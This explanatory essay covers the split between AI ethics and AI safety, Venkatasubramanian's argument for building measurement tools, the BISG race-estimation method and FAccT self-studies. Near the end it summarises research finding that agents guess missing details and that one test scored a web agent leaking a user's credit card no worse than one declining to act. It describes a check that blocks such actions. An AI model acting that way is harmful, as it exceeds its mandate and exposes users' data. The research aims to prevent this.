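Venkatasubramanian worried that Congress would soon lose interest in AI. "There's a sense that we get one shot," he told Bordelon. He feared that if lawmakers used it on the risk of extinction, they would neglect the harm AI was already doing. A spokesman for RAND, a think tank that Open Philanthropy funds, replied that analysts could and should discuss both dangers.

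Evidence from 2023 gives the spokesman some support. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, and members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes and workers' rights. After a wave of media coverage of extinction risk that spring, people searched Google for prominent critics of present-day AI, such as Timnit Gebru and Joy Buolamwini, about as often as before, or more often. Several of these critics gained Twitter followers faster than before. Their organisations continued to win large grants, and in November ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on current harms. Similarly, in environmental policy, richer countries reduced people's exposure to air pollution even as climate change became a dominant concern.

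None of this tests his claim directly. The executive order came from the White House, and introducing a bill is much easier than passing one. Followers and grants don't measure the time lawmakers spend on a subject, and air pollution might have fallen faster without the focus on climate. At least one event fits his worry. At the British government's AI summit in November 2023, three of the four discussions of risk concerned subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said existing international and national processes were better suited to problems such as bias.

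Public attention to extinction has since faded, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy. This allows a better test of whether fear of extinction made it harder to pass laws on bias or privacy. If it did, such laws should have become easier to pass, other things being equal. But the AI industry also greatly expanded its lobbying in 2025, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight*, which may have offset any such effect. Drafts of bills and interviews with the staff who wrote them would be more informative, since they could show whether anyone dropped a provision on current harms to make room for one on catastrophe.

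Even if Congress gets only one chance to legislate, someone who thinks extinction is a serious possibility could use that same point to argue for addressing extinction first. A single law could also address both risks, for instance by requiring companies to report incidents and admit outside auditors.

### Who gains from licensing

In 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed requiring companies to get a government licence to work on advanced AI. Venkatasubramanian told Politico that limits on who could work on "risky" AI would give today's leading companies an advantage. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, agreed, since only some companies would be able to meet the requirements.

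Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, argued the reverse. He wrote that rules for the most powerful models would impose costs specifically on rich companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and would give start-ups an advantage because they were building less dangerous systems. Critics had reason to ask about his employer's interests, since Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, though he pledged to direct any returns to philanthropy.

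Both sides may be right about different companies. Suppose a licence costs $20 million a year to obtain and keep. That is 1% of the budget of a company spending $2 billion a year on AI, but 20% for a rival spending $100 million. If the law exempts the rival's smaller models, the rival pays nothing and gains an advantage, as Levine expected. But the critics' objection applies as soon as the rival tries to build a model that can compete with the leaders, because it must then pay the $20 million.

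The companies were divided. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had urged Congress to adopt licensing, while Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed it because it "looks like picking winners". Politico reported in *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* that IBM and Meta later led a lobbying campaign against strict rules for advanced AI. This fits the critics' theory, since companies trying to catch up would want to avoid a barrier. But Transformer reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backs a network of political groups at the forefront of the industry's campaign against AI laws, which weakens the suspicion that OpenAI wants regulation as protection from rivals. A rule can still protect companies that dislike it, so the effect of a licence would depend more on its cost and on which models needed one than on who had lobbied for it.

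### How separate the communities are

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 1,775 papers from the two ethics conferences with 1,780 on AI safety, their term for the field that includes alignment. They used a language model to rate how far each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' concerns, and they checked some of the ratings by hand. They classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged. A narrow technical paper counts as disengaged even if its authors have nothing against the other field, so the figure mostly indicates that the two sides ignore each other in print. Only 32 papers set out to reject the other field's position, 26 of them from the ethics side, so the quarrel of 2023 was more prominent in the press than in the research.

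Few people write papers across the divide between AI safety and AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller studied 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. Their other results make the gap look smaller. Chains of at most five collaborations connected 16.9% of pairs of authors from opposite fields, compared with 21.5% when they assigned the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random. They also warned that contact between the fields depended on a few well-connected people, because the top 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest chains between the fields. But the figure was still 52.9% with random labels, so most of that dependence reflects how scientists collaborate in general.

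The list of signatories to FAccT's 2023 statement also complicates the idea of two camps. It includes Venkatasubramanian and Gebru, but also Andrew Critch, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, all known for work on alignment or existential risk, and Haydn Belfield of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. These four could sign without giving up their concern about extinction, because the statement called for action on present harms and didn't dismiss future ones.

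Another signer, Alan Chan, was the lead author of the FAccT paper on "increasingly agentic" systems. Chan and colleagues wrote that a system tends to be more of an agent when its designers specify the goal but not how to reach it, when it affects the world without a person in between, when it acts as if pursuing a goal, and when it plans over long periods. These are familiar concerns in alignment research, but the paper also discusses harm to marginalised groups. Chan and colleagues argued that machine learning systems were not fully under human control, but that the people who built them were still responsible for the harm the systems caused.

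## Venkatasubramanian's argument with his own community

FAccT's researchers agree that automated decisions can do serious harm, but they disagree about how to respond. Some think their job is to expose harmful systems and, where necessary, to argue that nobody should build them. Others want to give regulators, auditors and companies tools. Venkatasubramanian has published both criticism and tools, and in recent years he has argued that his colleagues build too little.

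### The case for refusal

Repairing a harmful system can help keep it in use, because a company whose product passes a fairness test can advertise the result. Researchers who help with the repairs have usually accepted the company's purpose. At FAccT's 2025 meeting, the sociologist Alex Hanna told the podcast Computer Says Maybe that the conference brings together people from large companies and activists committed to abolition. Hanna said that someone might reduce the worst harms at Microsoft and still be unable to stop Microsoft or Google from "participating in genocide". The conference programme includes a track for critics called CRAFT, which, according to ACM FAccT, has "critique, reflection, and power" at its core.

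*A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, 2019) took the argument for refusal to its extreme. In this satire, written for CHI, a conference on human–computer interaction, the three pose as consultants to a company that turns lonely old people into food. An algorithm searches social media and phone data for people with few friends, a second program picks out those who look over 60, and drones collect them. The consultants set out to make this system fair, accountable and transparent. The standards they cite include the accountability principles that Venkatasubramanian had co-signed.

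The first audit finds that the system selects 44.6% of white cisgender men (men who aren't transgender) for killing, but only 3.2% of white trans women. The company adds data on 3,000 more people, and the system then selects between 41% and 57% of every group. The rate for white cisgender men is still 44.6%, so the company has achieved fairness entirely by killing more people from the other groups.

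For accountability, the drone gives each person ten seconds to object and connects objectors to customer services. After a death, relatives have 30 days to appeal, and if they win, the company supplies another elderly person at a discount. For transparency, the drone lists the variables behind the decision, with the victim's score on each.

None of these repairs addresses whether the company may kill people at all. Keyes and colleagues raise this objection near the end, observing that the problem is sometimes that "they're making people into sausage". A strict auditor could reply that the company fails on accountability, since nobody can compensate the dead. But a company filling in a checklist could point to its appeals process. The satire does less damage to the advice Selbst and colleagues published the same year, because they told designers to ask first whether to build anything.

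Few real cases are this clear. Nobody has to turn pensioners into food, but a court has to decide who stays in jail before trial, with or without a risk score. If it drops the score, the judge's own biases remain. Refusal is most convincing when the whole activity could stop. If an institution will keep making the decision anyway, its critics also need to say how it should decide.

### "It depends"

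Venkatasubramanian faced that problem in the White House science office, where he was assistant director for science and justice. He held the post for 15 months, according to Hendrix (*Unpacking the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*). He told a Senate forum that his portfolio included developing the Blueprint (*The AI Insight Forum on Innovation*, 2023). Sorelle Friedler, his colleague from the workshops, worked in the same office and was one of the three officials who announced the Blueprint in October 2022 (Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer, *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*).

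The Blueprint has five principles. Automated systems should be safe and effective and shouldn't discriminate. People should have control over their data, should know when a system is being used and why it reached its result, and should be able to turn to a human instead. The document is not binding, as Brookings noted in *Opportunities and blind spots*, but it did have some influence. A 2023 executive order on racial equity repeated its definition of algorithmic discrimination almost word for word, according to a Fast Company article that CCC Blog quoted in *Former Council Member Suresh Venkatasubramanian Featured in Article* (2023).

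Venkatasubramanian described his dealings with officials in a talk at MIT on 1 October 2024. The detailed account comes from the host, Crystal Lee, who took notes live and takes responsibility for any mistakes, so the wording may not be his. Lee writes in *Moles, Snakes, and Turtles* that officials would tell him there was no easy way to measure bias, and he would reply that researchers had worked on it for more than ten years. He answered "it depends" each time when they then asked whether their false positive rate should be 8%, which measure of fairness to write into a policy, and which methods vendors should use to reduce bias.

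The answer was correct. A false positive rate of 8% means a program flags 80 of every 1,000 people it should have left alone. That may be tolerable if an insurer then rechecks a claim, but not if a court keeps someone in jail. Yet an official can't put "it depends" into a rule companies have to follow. He cited Colorado's draft insurance rules as an example of the detail required. They named a method for estimating customers' race and a statistical model for testing insurers' decisions.

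### Moles, snakes and turtles

In his abstract for the talk *Moles, Turtles, and Snakes*, Venkatasubramanian called critique an "arguably necessary counterweight" to hype about AI. But he suggested that "perhaps our desire to critique has gone a little too far", because researchers seemed unwilling to give any answer except "nothing" to the question "if not this, then what".

He used moles, snakes and turtles to explain his argument. The moles, from the game whack-a-mole, were measures or methods that one researcher proposes and others attack as the wrong ones. Lee's related reading for this point includes "Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems", which Venkatasubramanian co-wrote, so he was probably criticising his own papers too. The snakes were companies that wriggle around a rule. If a regulator sets a maximum error rate, a company may meet it without treating people any better.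 The turtles represented slow, steady building.

He wanted people to build "sensors, not solutions". A sensor detects that something odd is happening, much as a thermometer shows a fever, and a person then has to work out the cause. Investigators would use several sensors, chosen to suit the setting, so a company would find it harder to satisfy them all with one trick. He also wanted bodies such as NIST, the American standards agency, to set out good practice for each field. A court could then ask whether a company had acted reasonably, and could find it negligent if it had ignored the advice.

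His complaint is a little unfair to the critics, who often have an alternative. Selbst and colleagues suggested releasing non-violent defendants by default, which answers "if not this, then what" even though it needs no software. For the mulching company, "nothing" is the right answer. His point is stronger where people are already being harmed and nobody can prove it. A critic who wants to shut a system down also needs evidence, and a sensor could supply it.

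### Estimating race from a name and an address

His main example was Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which RAND developed. American law limits what lenders may ask about race, and some companies would rather not know. Without that information, nobody can directly check whether they treat racial groups differently. BISG estimates it from census data with this formula:

P(race | surname, place) = P(race | surname) × P(place | race) ÷ the sum of the same product over all races

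Suppose, for simplicity, that everyone is either Black or white. Of 100,000 people with a certain surname, 40,000 are Black and 60,000 are white. One neighbourhood is home to one in every 1,000 of the country's Black residents and one in every 5,000 of its white residents. It should contain about 40 Black people and 12 white people with that surname. Someone with this surname and address has a 40/52, or 77%, chance of being Black, compared with 40% based on the surname alone.

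The calculation assumes that among people of the same race, surname has nothing to do with where they live. That fails if, for example, Vietnamese and Indian Americans, whom the census groups together as Asian, settle in different places. According to Lee, Venkatasubramanian acknowledged that the assumption ignores patterns of segregation. BISG also underestimates the probabilities for smaller groups, such as Native Americans, and its errors correlate with people's social and economic circumstances. Because a surname can be badly misleading for some individuals, such as Kamala Harris, a variant adds first names.

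He still finds BISG useful because its probabilities are accurate across a population. If it gives 1,000 people a 77% chance of being Black, about 770 of them should be, even if nobody can tell which ones. He praised the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, for publishing its code for the method. According to Lee, the bureau had used BISG to argue that a Chicago car dealership discriminated against Latino borrowers, although the dealership said it didn't collect data on ethnicity.

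But even accurate probabilities can give the wrong measure of discrimination. A lender might, for example, have 100 applicants from each of two neighbourhoods. BISG correctly gives everyone in the first an 80% chance of being Black and everyone in the second a 20% chance. The lender approves 50 people from the first and 80 from the second. Weighting the decisions by these probabilities produces approval rates of 56% for Black applicants and 74% for white applicants, a gap of 18 points. But if the lender also favours white applicants within each neighbourhood, it could really have approved 48 of the 100 Black applicants and 82 of the 100 white ones, a gap of 34 points. BISG misses almost half of that gap because it gives approved and rejected applicants from the same neighbourhood the same probability of being Black.

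His group proposed a remedy in *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024). The decision often contains information about race, so their algorithm cBISG estimates race separately for each combination of place and outcome. In the example, 88% of the people rejected in the first neighbourhood might be Black, but only 72% of those approved. In the second, the figures might be 40% and 15%. These four numbers give the correct gap of 34 points. Another algorithm, MICSG, learns from the outcome and the estimates of an existing method such as BISG.

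Someone has to know the race of at least some applicants to learn such figures. Venkatasubramanian suggested letting companies collect a small amount of this data solely to check for bias, or collect it after making their decisions.

BISG supports the case for building, since critics identified its flaws and researchers then used those findings to improve it. It also shows the risk, because a regulator who believed the 18-point figure would have been too lenient with the lender. Venkatasubramanian declined to say whether BISG was good or bad, and he didn't think courts should necessarily adopt it as their standard. He wanted guidance on when each method is suitable.

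### From the 2025 keynote to AI agents

He gave FAccT's opening keynote, "Are we winning yet? FAccT, AI governance, and the shape of what comes next", in Athens on 23 June 2025, according to ACM FAccT (2025). CNTR (2025), the research centre he directs at Brown, wrote that the talk would be on the conference's YouTube channel, but no recording, transcript or attendee's account has been found.

In the abstract published by ACM FAccT, Venkatasubramanian wrote that the demand for structural critique "must coexist with the need for operational pathways" and asked how the community could keep building something "both honest and useful". This abstract is milder than the MIT one. In it, he praised FAccT's work as a "living breathing paradigm" and didn't repeat the claim that critique had gone too far. He may have been harsher on stage, but there is no evidence of it.

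He reused the title *Are we winning yet?* that September for a talk at the University of Rhode Island. In the abstract, he wrote that AI policy priorities had "shifted almost 180 degrees" (Venkatasubramanian, 2025). The White House's announcement of the Blueprint is now on an archived site marked "frozen in time". He argued that the lessons of the past decade still applied, and grouped them under framing the problem, measuring how real it is, and building tools to measure and reduce it. One of his examples was better estimation of race and other missing attributes.

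In 2026 he and his doctoral student Victor Ojewale applied this approach to AI agents, which can edit records or make payments without a person approving each step. They won a best paper award at RLEval, a workshop on evaluating agents (Brown CS, 2026). The workshop met in San Jose on 26 May, and its organisers included researchers from the companies Handshake and Oracle (RLEval, 2026).

In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) begin by criticizing most existing tests for scoring an agent on whether it finishes its task, so that an agent that guesses a missing detail can beat one that stops to ask. They cite an earlier finding that tests of web agents gave a score of zero both to an agent that declined to act and to one that leaked a user's credit card.

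They then propose a check outside the model that blocks the agent's next action in three situations:

- Required information is missing. If a manager writes "give Sarah a bonus", the agent needs to know which Sarah, how much and why.
- The agent can't confirm something it relies on, such as whether its previous action worked.
- The action would have serious consequences and nobody has explicitly approved it.

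The agent then asks a question, runs one limited check or hands the task to a person, and the system records the reason for the pause. In a preliminary evaluation with 144 scenarios and seven model families, the checks blocked 87.5–91% of hazardous actions. About one in ten still got through, which would be too many for an agent that handles large payments. When the agent did have permission, the system scored 75–92% for usability. Other researchers have begun to take up the argument. *AgentAbstain* (2026), for example, studies whether agents refrain from acting when they should.

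### Whether FAccT criticises too much

FAccT's members have studied their own community, and their results only partly support Venkatasubramanian. In *Four Years of FAccT*, Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022) classified 224 papers from the 2018 to 2021 conferences by hand and used software to find common topics and map citations. They also surveyed 918 authors, reviewers and organisers, but only 60 replied, so the answers show which complaints existed but not how common they were.

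Fairness was a topic in 69% of the papers, while accountability and transparency each appeared in 26%. Most of the work on fairness concerned unequal outcomes between groups. Research on accountability mainly offered auditing tools and industry standards for companies to govern themselves, and contained little about regulation or enforcement. That helps explain why officials struggled to get usable answers. The community did more than criticise, since many of its members were already building tools, though seldom for regulators.

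The survey respondents disagreed with one another. Several complained of solutionism, and one said that FAccT's researchers tended to improve technologies gradually without questioning them. Another thought the scholarship had become "all about" criticism, and asked whether members wanted to be people who do "stuff" or people who complain about it. A third described a divide between those who count small improvements as progress and those who think only revolutionary change matters.

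The conference has since grown, receiving 812 submissions and accepting 218 papers in 2025, according to ACM FAccT's *Reflections on the FAccT 2025 Review Process* (2025). More than half of the submissions were labelled "evaluations and evaluation practices". This looks like a move towards the measurement that Venkatasubramanian wants, although researchers can also use evaluations to criticise someone else's system.

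In an online poll that opened three days after his keynote, more people agreed than disagreed with his complaint about practical work, but many passed. *Taking Stock at FAccT* (Dudy, Simson and Long, 2026) reports that 128 people voted on 59 statements, most of them written by participants. On the statement that FAccT does badly at giving people outside universities practical guidance for building responsible technology, 41% agreed, 42% passed and about 17% disagreed. On the statement that the conference offers too few chances to design and build things together, 38% agreed and 44% passed. The voters were volunteers and may not be typical of the community.
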